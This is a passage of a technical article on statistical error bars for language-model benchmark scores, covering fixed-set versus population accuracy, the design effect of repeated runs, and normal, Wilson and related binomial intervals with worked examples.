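# Confidence intervals for benchmark accuracy when results are correlated

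## What an error bar on a benchmark score describes

A benchmark for language models is a fixed list of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. A language model's output is partly random, so it can solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often give the model each question several times and report the average over all attempts as the score. An error bar is a range around the score that indicates how far chance could have moved it.

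Chance can change a benchmark score by several points. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests in which models operate software tools, reports 23 full runs of one evaluation with the same 95 tasks and the same configuration. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4%. Some of that spread came from the grading, because another language model judged the answers against criteria that the software regenerated for each evaluation. Someone who saw only one run could have seen a score more than 11 points below the mean or more than 7 points above it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

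### The table behind the score

The raw results of an evaluation form a table with q rows, one for each question, and n columns, one for each run. A run is one pass through the whole benchmark. Each cell holds a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for a wrong one. Adding up row j gives x_j, the number of correct runs on question j, and dividing by n gives the observed success rate p̂_j = x_j/n. The score is the average of all qn cells, which equals the average of the observed rates:

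score = (x_1 + … + x_q)/(qn) = (p̂_1 + … + p̂_q)/q

The observed rate p̂_j estimates p_j, the unobserved probability that the model solves question j on any one attempt. With few runs, this estimate is imprecise. A model that solves a question 80% of the time will get it right in all four of four runs about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so four correct answers in four runs do not establish that p_j is 1.

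Suppose a model answers each question on a 30-question benchmark 4 times. Real tests can be this small. The MathArena evaluation platform uses AIME 2026, a high-school competition with 30 problems, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Suppose the model's results are as follows.

| Correct runs out of 4 | Number of questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
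| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 79 |

The model gave 79 correct answers out of 120, a score of 65.8%. Every interval in the later sections starts from these counts.

All four runs agree on 22 of the 30 questions. If the 120 answers were independent, each with a 65.8% chance of being correct, all four runs would be expected to agree on only about 6 questions (0.658⁴ + 0.342⁴ ≈ 0.20, and 30 × 0.20 = 6). Real models also tend to get the same result each time they attempt a question. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems.

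This matters because the textbook formula for the uncertainty of a proportion holds for independent outcomes, and benchmark outcomes can depend on each other in three ways:

- Runs of the same question resemble each other because they share one p_j. To someone who does not know p_j, a success on the first run makes a success on the second more likely.
- Questions from the same source can be easy or hard together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of reading tests with several questions about one passage, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) argues that a team planning an evaluation has to choose its number of sources as well as its number of problems.
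- A shift can affect a whole run, so that many cells in one column rise or fall together. Zhou and colleagues did not monitor for this, but they name caching and drift in the provider's service as possible causes of dependence between runs.

### Why a standard error bar is not a 95% interval

A standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers scatters. The standard error of a score is the standard deviation of the scores that evaluators would get if they repeated the whole evaluation many times. Motulsky (2014), in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, warns against confusing the standard error with the scatter of the data themselves. With enough observations, the standard error of a mean becomes tiny even when the individual values vary widely.

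Across the 23 repeats of the tool-use evaluation, the scores had a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. This is a direct estimate of the standard error of a single-run score on those 95 tasks. Most evaluators have only one score, so they have to estimate its standard error from the cells of the table.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure that, in repeated sampling, has a 95% probability of producing an interval that contains the true value, whatever that value is. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives this definition, which goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The stated percentage is the nominal level, and the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true value is its coverage. Coverage can differ from the nominal level when the assumptions behind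 the procedure fail. A nominal 95% interval is overconfident if it contains the true value in only 85% of repetitions, and wider than it needs to be if it does so in 99%.

The percentage attached to a confidence interval is how often the procedure would capture the true value over many repetitions, not the probability that one printed interval contains it. Morey and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating a mean from two observations. It returns the whole number line if the first observation is larger and an empty interval otherwise. The result contains the mean half the time, so the procedure has 50% coverage, but anyone who sees the result knows whether it contains the mean. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, adds that even the long-run percentage holds only if all the assumptions used in the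 calculation are correct.

Ian Arawjo, a researcher who writes about evaluation statistics, considers this distinction largely irrelevant to practical decisions and is more concerned about what people plot (Arawjo, 2026, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*). That view is reasonable for someone glancing at a single chart. But the distinction matters when choosing between interval methods, because coverage shows whether a method delivers its nominal level.

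If a score follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), then over many repetitions it lands within one standard error of the true value about 68% of the time, and within 1.96 standard errors 95% of the time. Score ± 1 standard error is therefore roughly a 68% interval, and score ± 1.96 standard errors is a 95% interval. The multiplier 1.96 is the normal quantile for 95%, written z. With very few observations, the confidence level of the ± 1 standard error interval falls below 68%, because the standard error is itself a rough estimate. Motulsky puts it at only 58% for three observations.

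If a bar shows one standard error and extends 3 points either side of a score, a 95% interval would extend almost 6 points either side. Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beneath the score. This is fine when it is clearly labelled, since readers can multiply it by 1.96 to work out the 95% interval. They can't convert an unlabelled bar on a chart because they don't know what it shows. Arawjo found a Scale AI leaderboard whose bars were labelled only as a "range", and an Anthropic chart whose caption gave a resampling method but not whether the bars were standard errors or confidence intervals. Google DeepMind had reported accuracy plus or minus a standard error. The only report Arawjo found that used 95% intervals as error bars was from METR, which evaluates AI models.

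### Fixed-set accuracy and population accuracy

Standard error and coverage both refer to repeating the evaluation, and there are two ways to do that.

If evaluators repeatedly collected new answers to the same questions, the scores would vary only because of randomness in the model's answers. Over many repetitions, the scores would average out to the *fixed-set accuracy*, the mean of the p_j over the questions in the benchmark. This is the right target for someone who wants to know how well the model does on these particular questions.

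Evaluators could instead draw new questions of the same kind each time and collect answers to those. Scores would then vary with the questions drawn as well as with chance in each answer. They would average out at the *population accuracy*, the model's mean success probability over a wider population of questions from which the benchmark is treated as a sample. This is the target for someone who wants to know how well the model would do on next year's exam, provided that next year's questions come from the same population. An interval for population accuracy estimates the average score over many such exams, and the score on any one exam would vary around that average.

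In *New Report*, a summary published in February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction, calling fixed-set accuracy "benchmark accuracy" and population accuracy "generalized accuracy". NIST observes that evaluators often report a single figure without saying which they mean, and that the two require different uncertainty calculations.

In the example, 65.8% is the natural estimate of both, but the error bars differ. An extreme case from Ye (2026), *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the model always solves half the questions and never solves the other half. Every repeat with the same questions then gives exactly 50%, so the fixed-set accuracy has no sampling uncertainty. A fresh set of questions would contain a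 different mix of solvable and unsolvable ones, so the score would change. The 30-question example leans towards this extreme, since the model solved 16 questions every time and never solved 6 others.

In NIST's results on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

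### The argument over which target to use

Miller assumes that the questions in a benchmark are a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions. This lets an evaluator study the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, rather than just performance on its particular questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, describes the concern behind this approach, which is that a model may outscore another because it was lucky in the choice of questions. If the analysis accounts for that luck, its conclusions should generally hold on a new benchmark with the same distribution of difficulty.

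Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that accounting for noise in the answers alone is enough only when the specific questions are what matters, as with a driving test whose questions are public or an attempt to solve particular open problems in mathematics. On most benchmarks, people care about the underlying ability. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. If each model always answers a given question the same way, B wins by two every time the test is repeated. But a new draw of 100 questions would typically shift a model's count by about 5, so the lead is poor evidence that B is better at questions of this kind.

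Ye argues for the fixed set on the grounds that a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems. The differences in difficulty between them are therefore not sampling noise, and an interval that counts them as noise is too wide for the question at hand. Ye considers the fixed set the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a fixed collection such as a bank of exam items. Ye uses the population target for claims in which the problems stand in for a wider range of tasks, such as claims about whether a training method narrows what a model can solve.

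A fixed target is also useful when running the whole benchmark costs too much. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, estimate a model's accuracy on a large collection of questions by testing it on only some of them. The selection of questions involves chance, but they all come from a finite list that the evaluators already have, and the result applies only to that list.

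The fixed-set view is convenient because it requires no account of where the questions came from. The population view does require one, and it is often weak. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems from the programming site LeetCode. They acknowledge that this is a census of one time window and not a random draw, call the population reading "an idealisation", and report results for both targets. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking the material that was easiest to get. Some benchmarks select questions more deliberately. For its Apex benchmark, MathArena kept difficult competition problems that every model it tested had failed to solve. Those 12 problems are at most a sample of problems that the models available in August 2025 failed to solve, and adding an error bar does not make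 them a representative sample of competition mathematics.

Ye and Wang agree on the mathematics. They come closest to disagreeing about comparisons between models, which Ye lists among the uses of the fixed set and Wang treats as a reason to account for variation in which questions are drawn. The right treatment depends on the claim the evaluator wants to defend. In Wang's example, B certainly has the higher success rate on the fixed set of 100 questions, but the same data barely support the claim that B is better across the population of similar questions.

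Leaderboard readers usually want to know how well a model would do on the wider population of questions, which is a good reason to give them the population interval. If the benchmark's questions are a poor sample of that population, the population interval understates the uncertainty about the model's ability, and the narrower fixed-set interval understates it even more. Doubts about random sampling are therefore not a reason to prefer the fixed-set interval.

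## How question difficulty and run-to-run noise add up

The error bars for fixed-set and population accuracy differ because questions vary in difficulty for a given model. Two quantities, W and B, determine both error bars. W is the mean of p_j(1−p_j) over the questions and measures how much the model's results vary between runs of the same question. B is the variance of p_j across the questions and measures how much their difficulty varies for that model. Wang calls W the prediction variance and B the data variance.

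### From one answer to the whole score

The derivation assumes that runs are independent once p_j is given. If the model solves a question 80% of the time, its chance of solving it on the second run is still 80% whatever the result of the first. It also assumes that answers to different questions do not affect each other.

A single run on question j gives 1 with probability p_j and 0 otherwise. Its variance is p_j(1−p_j), which peaks at 0.25 when p_j is 0.5 and falls to 0 when the model always or never solves the question. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n, so the observed rate p̂_j varies around p_j with variance p_j(1−p_j)/n. The score is the average of q such rates. The variance of an average of q independent quantities is the sum of their variances divided by q², so for repeats with the same questions:

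variance around fixed-set accuracy = (1/q²) · Σ p_j(1−p_j)/n = W/(qn)

For population accuracy, each repeat also draws new questions. The observed rate on a randomly drawn question varies partly because p_j differs between questions, with variance B, and partly because p̂_j scatters around p_j, with average variance W/n. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, allows the two to be added. Averaging over q independently drawn questions then gives:

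variance around population accuracy = (B + W/n)/q

Here W and B describe the wider population of questions, whereas in the fixed-set formula W describes only the questions in the benchmark. In either case, evaluators estimate them from the same table. Extra runs reduce W/n but do not change B, so past a certain point only extra questions make the estimate of population accuracy more precise.

### What pooling gets wrong

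The textbook formula treats all qn outcomes as independent draws with one success probability, and gives the variance score(1−score)/(qn). To compare this with the two correct variances, write p̄ for the mean of the p_j. W is p̄ minus the mean of the p_j², and B is the mean of the p_j² minus p̄². Adding them gives p̄ − p̄², or p̄(1−p̄). Apart from sampling error in the score, pooling therefore assumes:

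pooled variance = (B + W)/(qn)

For accuracy on a fixed set of questions, this is too large by B/(qn), because it counts differences in question difficulty as noise even though every repeat uses the same questions.

For population accuracy it is too small. Dividing the correct variance by the pooled one gives (nB + W)/(B + W), which simplifies to:

1 + (n−1)ρ, where ρ = B/(B + W)

The fraction ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of single-run variance that comes from differences between questions. It is also the correlation between two runs of the same randomly drawn question. The whole factor is called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1965 work by Kish on surveys that sample several people from each neighbourhood. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so ten people from one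 street provide less information than ten people from ten streets. Similarly, ten runs of one question provide less information than one run of each of ten questions.

An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so a design effect of 4 makes the pooled interval half as wide as it should be for new questions. For the fixed set, the pooled variance is too large by a factor of 1/(1−ρ), regardless of the number of runs. For new questions, the error grows with n, so Miller calls the pooled standard error inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge to the right value as the data grow.

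The table shows the range using three imaginary benchmarks, each with 30 questions, 4 runs and a model accuracy of 50%. The last three columns give standard errors in percentage points.

| Success probabilities | W | B | ρ | Design effect | Fixed-set | Pooled | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every question | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
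| 0 on half, 1 on half | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

The pooled column never changes because the pooled formula uses only the score and the number of runs. The formula is right for both targets when every question is equally hard, as when a model guesses at random on multiple-choice questions that all have the same number of options.

The bottom row is the extreme case from the previous section, in which the fixed-set score has no noise. The pooled formula still gives a standard error of 4.6 points, and with 100 runs per question instead of 4, it would give 0.9 points. The correct standard error for population accuracy would still be 9.1 points, because 96 more identical runs add no information about questions outside the benchmark.

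The evenly spread case comes from Miller, who uses it to warn against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) to get steadier scores. On true-or-false questions at temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it is always right when p_j is above 0.5 and always wrong when p_j is below 0.5. This turns the middle row of the table into the bottom row. The run-to-run noise vanishes, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra runs cannot reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the accuracy itself. If the p_j had been spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the mean would have risen from 2/3 to 3/4.

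### Estimating W and B from the table

Evaluators do not know the p_j, so they have to work from the observed rates. Simply averaging p̂_j(1−p̂_j) underestimates W. With a single run per question, for instance, every p̂_j is 0 or 1 and the average is always 0, however random the model is. In general the average comes out too small by a factor of (n−1)/n, so the unbiased estimator is:

Ŵ = (1/q) · Σ p̂_j(1−p̂_j) · n/(n−1)

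The variance of the observed rates across questions, s², has the opposite problem as an estimate of B. It includes the scatter of each p̂_j around its p_j, which adds W/n on average. Subtracting that gives:

B̂ = s² − Ŵ/n

Here s² uses the divisor q−1. B̂ can be negative when the questions barely differ in difficulty, and evaluators then usually set it to zero.

In the 30-question example, only the 8 questions with mixed results contribute to Ŵ. Two questions with 3 correct runs out of 4 contribute 0.1875 each, three with 2 out of 4 contribute 0.25 each, and three with 1 out of 4 contribute 0.1875 each. The rest of the calculation runs as follows:

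- mean of p̂_j(1−p̂_j) = 1.6875/30 = 0.05625
- Ŵ = 0.05625 × 4/3 = 0.075
- s² = 0.1745
- B̂ = 0.1745 − 0.075/4 = 0.1557
- ρ = 0.1557/(0.1557 + 0.075) = 0.675
- design effect = 1 + 3 × 0.675 = 3.02

About two-thirds of the variance of a single answer therefore comes from which question it is, and one-third from chance on that question. The same 79 correct answers out of 120 lead to three standard errors:

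| Calculation | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-set: Ŵ/(qn) | 0.075/120 = 0.00063 | 2.5 points |
| Pooled: score(1−score)/(qn) | 0.2249/120 = 0.00187 | 4.3 points |
| Population: (B̂ + Ŵ/n)/q | 0.1745/30 = 0.00582 | 7.6 points |

The numerator in the population row is just s², since B̂ + Ŵ/n puts back what the estimator of B took out. Evaluators who want only the population standard error can skip the decomposition. They need it for the fixed-set error bar and for ρ. (Ŵ + B̂ is 0.231 here, slightly more than the 0.225 in the pooled row, because s² divides by 29 and not 30.)

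The small correction for n matters because omitting it causes the same sort of error on every question, which a larger benchmark does not average away. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by estimating variances from 5 answers per problem and comparing them with estimates from 1,000 answers per problem. Leaving out the correction produced a relative error of 70% in the estimate of how much the choice of questions affects the difference between two models, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

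A more obvious way to measure run-to-run noise is to compute the score of each full run and see how much those n scores vary. Wang simulated 100 questions and 5 runs, with every answer having a 50% chance of being correct. The estimate from whole-run scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate built up question by question, because it relied on only five scores, while the other averaged 100 small estimates, one for each question. This advantage depends on chance acting separately on each question. The question-by-question estimate misses anything that shifts a whole run at once, which the variation between whole-run scores includes.

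One run per question is not enough to separate W from B. Zhou and colleagues checked how many runs are enough by estimating ρ from half of their problems and comparing it with the value from the other half. The average error was about 0.1 with two or three runs, and it was still 0.08 with all five because the two halves contained different problems.

### How much extra runs can help

The effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent answers that would estimate population accuracy equally well. The 120 answers in the example are equivalent to about 40 independent ones. With unlimited runs per question, the effective sample size would rise only to q/ρ, or about 44.

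The same limit applies whenever people query a model repeatedly about one item. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured it for language models that grade answers. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, ten ratings of one item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

According to Zhou and colleagues, going from one run per question to infinitely many divides the population variance by at most 1 + W/B. In the example, that factor is 1.48, so unlimited runs would make the population interval 18% narrower than a single run would. Four runs already make it 13% narrower.

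Whether extra runs are worthwhile then depends on what a new question costs. If only runs cost money, the best plan is one run on each of as many questions as possible. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a budget of 400 runs when B is five times W. Running 100 questions 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 questions 40 times each. But good questions with reliable grading are often expensive. Zhou and colleagues find that the best number of runs per question is √(W·c_p/(B·c_g)), where c_p is the cost of adding a question and c_g the cost of one run. On their benchmark, five runs per question would be best if a new question cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as a run.

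### The split on a programming benchmark

Zhou and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of W and B for single scores. They collected the five runs per problem twice, once with a detailed prompt and once with a minimal one. LeetCode's judge graded all 15,840 programs. Their medians leave out two of the 16 models, whose settings were inconsistent with the rest.

The median ρ was 0.744 with the detailed prompt and 0.774 with the minimal one. Run-to-run noise affected few problems, since the average model's five runs all agreed on 79.7% of them. The median ceiling was 1.34, so for a typical model, repeated runs could narrow the population interval by at most 14%. The largest possible reduction for any of the 14 models was 23%.

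The table shows four of the models under the detailed prompt. The last three columns give the full width of a 95% interval in percentage points. The pooled interval is a Wilson interval on all 495 runs. Zhou and colleagues computed the population interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the problems, and the runs within each problem, and records how much the score varies.

| Model | Score | W | B | ρ | Fixed-set | Pooled | Population |
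|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.59 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 0.087 | 0.163 | 0.65 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.78 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.011 | 0.218 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 18.6 |

The median population interval was 2.05 times as wide as the pooled one, close to the factor of 1.99 expected from the design effect at the median ρ. The pooled interval was a median 1.96 times as wide as the fixed-set interval. Pooling therefore gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set. The population-to-pooled ratio varied little between models, from 1.94 to 2.22. The pooled-to-fixed-set ratio ranged from 1.55 to 4.50 and was highest for Qwen-Turbo, the most repeatable model.

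Pooled intervals would also have made the leaderboard look more settled than it was. Zhou and colleagues compared each model with the one ranked just below it, using the same resampled problems for both. At the 95% level, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs remained unresolved, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus, which were 5.5 points apart. The data therefore do not show that Flash-Lite would keep its lead on 99 new problems. It did have the higher success rate on the 99 problems tested, because the fixed-set intervals for the two models are 4.5 and 4.2 points wide, which gives a margin of only about 3 points on the difference.

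These figures come from one benchmark, in one programming language, with most models at a temperature of 0.3. Studies of repeated sampling commonly use temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, where W would probably be larger and ρ smaller. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would also have a smaller ρ. Some of W may come from variation in timing rather than from the models, since the judge failed 7.3% of the programs for running too slowly, and timing can differ between two submissions of identical code.

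The independence assumption could also fail. If a provider stored its first answer and returned it on every later run, W would appear near 0 and ρ near 1. Only Qwen-Turbo came close to that pattern, and the data cannot show whether caching was the reason. Pass rates differed by at most 1.4 points between the five run labels, but this comparison could not detect gradual drift because the labels did not record the order in which the provider processed the requests.

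### Agents, and differences between models

The split can be quite different when models search the web and use tools. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their systems 64 times per question. ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from several documents. The lowest value was for GPT-4o with search on GAIA's hardest level, where it scored 6.6%.

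W is a better guide than ρ to how much a score on a fixed set of questions will move. Mustahsan and colleagues read ρ as a measure of reliability and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if ρ also rises. This reading is questionable because ρ is a ratio, and it can be higher for a model with a noisier score. On that hardest level, GPT-5 scored 44.2% with a ρ of 0.63, about twice GPT-4o's. Since W + B is roughly score(1−score), W was about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 therefore had the noisier score on a fixed set of questions, and its ρ was higher because its success rates differed more between questions.

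The paper gives the correct decomposition but uses the pooled formula for its confidence interval. With 64 runs per question and a ρ of 0.66, which GPT-4o had on GAIA's middle level, the design effect is about 43, so the pooled interval would be 6.5 times too narrow for estimating accuracy on new questions.

Wang's simple model of the split assumes that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters p and 1−p, where p is the overall accuracy. W and B are then equal, so ρ is exactly 0.5. Wang found that this fit real results well, but those results combined the answers of several models with similar accuracy. When models disagree about a question, combining their answers moves its success rate towards the middle, so ρ can be higher for a single model. In Zhou and colleagues' data, ρ was above 0.5 under both prompts for all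 14 models included in the medians.

Wang's best-known finding, that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise, applies to the difference between two models tested on the same questions, not to the score of one model. Wang's published results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, include both cases. For a single model with one run per task, the total standard error is 2.2 points and the part due to the choice of tasks is 1.8, so tasks account for about two-thirds of the variance. For the difference between two models, the total is 1.9 points and the part due to the choice of tasks is 0.22, so tasks account for only about 1% of the variance.

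The reversal happens because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. An unusually difficult set of questions lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them almost unchanged. Run-to-run noise is independent in each model, so it does not cancel. Which source of noise is larger still depends on temperature. In Wang's comparisons on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from the questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from the runs at 0.8, while the total was about the same. Zhou and colleagues' limit on how much repeated runs can help therefore applies to the error bar on one model's score. When two similar models are compared on the same test, averaging over more runs can make the comparison several times more precise.

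## Pooling every run: the normal and Wilson intervals

The simplest interval for a benchmark score ignores which question each answer came from. It treats the whole table as N = qn independent trials with the same success probability p, like N tosses of a biased coin. The normal and Wilson intervals for p both assume this model, and evaluators apply both to pooled benchmark runs.

Some evaluations do fit the coin model. Repeated runs of one prompt have the same success probability, and they are independent as long as no run affects another. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when language models step in to protect a user, has this design, with one scenario and 30 responses per condition. It uses Wilson intervals to describe the variation within each condition and warns against using them to draw conclusions about other scenarios.

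The normal and Wilson intervals also suit one run on each of N randomly drawn questions, if the target is population accuracy. Although the questions differ in difficulty, each answer has the same chance of being correct before its question is drawn, and that chance is the population accuracy. With n = 1, the design effect 1 + (n−1)ρ is 1.

### The normal interval

For large N, the score roughly follows a normal distribution around p with variance p(1−p)/N. Nobody knows p, so the normal interval, also called the Wald interval, puts the score in its place:

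score ± z·√(score(1−score)/N)

In the 30-question example, with 79 correct answers in 120 trials, the pooled standard error was 4.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 8.5 points, so the interval runs from 57.3% to 74.3%.

The normal interval's weak point is that it estimates the spread of the score by using the score in place of the true p. When a model's success rate is high, a lucky set of answers raises the score and also shrinks the estimated standard error, so the interval is both too high and too narrow.

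### Deriving the Wilson interval

The Wilson interval, which E. B. Wilson published in 1927, avoids the substitution by testing possible values of p one at a time. For each candidate value, the evaluator works out the standard error that the score would have if that value were true. If the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors, the candidate stays in the interval. Statisticians call this check a score test (the name has nothing to do with benchmark scores), and they call collecting the surviving candidates "inverting" the test. A candidate p survives if:

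|score − p| ≤ z·√(p(1−p)/N)

The normal interval uses the same rule but replaces p(1−p) with score(1−score). Wilson's interval treats the variance as a function of p, which Dembinski and Schmelling call the "crucial improvement" over the normal interval (*Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments*, 2021).

In the example, a candidate value of p = 74% gives a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26/120), or 4.0 points. The observed 65.8% is 8.2 points lower, which is 2.04 standard errors, so the test rejects 74%. The normal interval uses a standard error of 4.3 points, so the same difference is only 1.89 standard errors and the interval includes 74%.

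There is no need to test candidates one by one. Squaring both sides of the condition and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic inequality:

(N + z²)·p² − (2N·score + z²)·p + N·score² ≤ 0

The surviving candidates lie between the two roots, which are the limits of the Wilson interval:

[score + z²/(2N) ± z·√(score(1−score)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

For 79 correct answers out of 120, the centre is 65.3% and the half-width is 8.4 points. The interval runs from 57.0% to 73.7%.

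The centre is slightly below the score because Wilson's formula takes a weighted average of the score and 50%, with weights N/(N+z²) and z²/(N+z²). At the 95% level, this is the same as adding 3.84 imaginary trials, half of them correct. With 120 real trials, the weight on 50% is 3.1%.

The interval extends further toward one half because p(1−p) is largest there. Candidates nearer to one half have larger standard errors, so they can be further from the score and still be in the interval. In the example, the interval extends 8.9 points below the score and 7.9 points above it.

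The limits always lie between 0 and 1. For any candidate p outside that range, p(1−p) is negative, and the squared distance on the other side of the inequality can't be less than a negative number.

The choice of formula matters more when there are fewer trials. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) uses the example of an 88% success rate. With 300 trials, the normal interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%. With 30 trials, the normal interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%.

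### Scores at or near 0% and 100%

If a model gets all 120 answers right, score(1−score) is zero and the normal interval shrinks to the single point 100%. This is clearly too narrow, because a model with a 98% success probability would also get 120 independent answers right about 9% of the time.

The Wilson calculation is short in this case. With a score of 1, the condition becomes (1−p)² ≤ z²p(1−p)/N. Dividing by 1−p and rearranging gives:

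p ≥ N/(N + z²) = 120/123.84 = 96.9%

The Wilson interval is therefore 96.9% to 100%. For 0 correct out of 120, it is the mirror image, 0% to 3.1%.

Scores near, but not at, 0% or 100% cause a different problem, because the normal interval can include impossible values. With 118 correct out of 120, the normal interval runs from 96.0% to 100.6%, and the Wilson interval from 94.1% to 99.5%. Cutting the normal interval off at 100% would remove the impossible values but leave its lower limit too high.

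Both problems occur in real evaluations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, computed normal intervals for models on a 20-question test of tool use and for first attempts at 15 competition mathematics problems. On both tests, some intervals had zero width and others went beyond the possible range. (The CLT of the title is the central limit theorem, the result that justifies the normal approximation.)

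Several recent benchmark papers use Wilson intervals for this reason. *LatentMD* (2026), which tests for formatting errors in text written by language models, gives the example of 180 successes in 180 trials, where the Wilson interval is 97.9% to 100%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports the share of tasks in a group that have some property, such as a flaw that lets a model pass without properly solving the task. Many of those rates are close to zero, and a normal interval around a rate of exactly zero would imply certainty "simply because no events were observed". *Not the Same Protector* reports a Wilson interval with a lower bound of 88.6% for 30 successes in 30 trials.

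### Three other intervals for the same problem

The Agresti–Coull interval is a simplified version of Wilson's. At the 95% level, it adds two correct and two wrong answers to the data and then applies the normal formula.

The Clopper–Pearson interval replaces the normal approximation with exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the value of p at which a result at least as high as the observed one has a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which a result at least as low has that same probability. Its coverage never falls below the nominal level if the trials are independent and share one p.

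The pooled Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts with a probability distribution for p, the Jeffreys prior, which is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, and updates it with the data. After x correct answers in N trials, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(x + ½, N − x + ½). The interval's limits cut off 2.5% of the posterior at each end.

If every answer is wrong, the posterior's lower cut-off is slightly above 0, so the interval would exclude the values closest to 0, which fit the data best. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) therefore sets the lower limit to 0 when every answer is wrong and the upper limit to 1 when every answer is correct. Without this rule, coverage would fall to zero as p approached 0 or 1.

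The table shows all five intervals at the 95% level.

| Interval | 79 of 120 correct | 120 of 120 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 57.3% to 74.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 57.0% to 73.7% | 96.9% to 100% |
| Agresti–Coull | 56.9% to 73.7% | 96.2% to 100.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 56.6% to 74.2% | 97.0% to 100% |
| Pooled Jeffreys | 57.1% to 73.9% | 97.9% to 100% |

The pooled Jeffreys interval is easy to confuse with the Jeffreys-smoothed interval, which the next section derives, because both add half a success and half a failure. The pooled version adds them once, to the total of 79 correct and 41 wrong, and takes its limits from the posterior for a single p, so it depends on the coin model. The smoothed version avoids that dependence by adding them to each of the 30 questions separately and using the adjusted rates only to estimate the variance. Its interval is still the score plus or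 minus a margin.

### Coverage when trials are independent

Brown and colleagues calculated the exact coverage of these intervals for independent trials with the same success probability. As these pairs of cases show, the normal interval's coverage jumps up and down as the number of trials grows, though most users expect it to approach 95% steadily.

| True p | Trials | Coverage of the nominal 95% normal interval |
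|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 95.1% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 91.9% |
| 0.106 | 100 | 95.2% |
| 0.107 | 100 | 91.1% |
| 0.005 | 591 | 94.5% |
| 0.005 | 592 | 79.2% |

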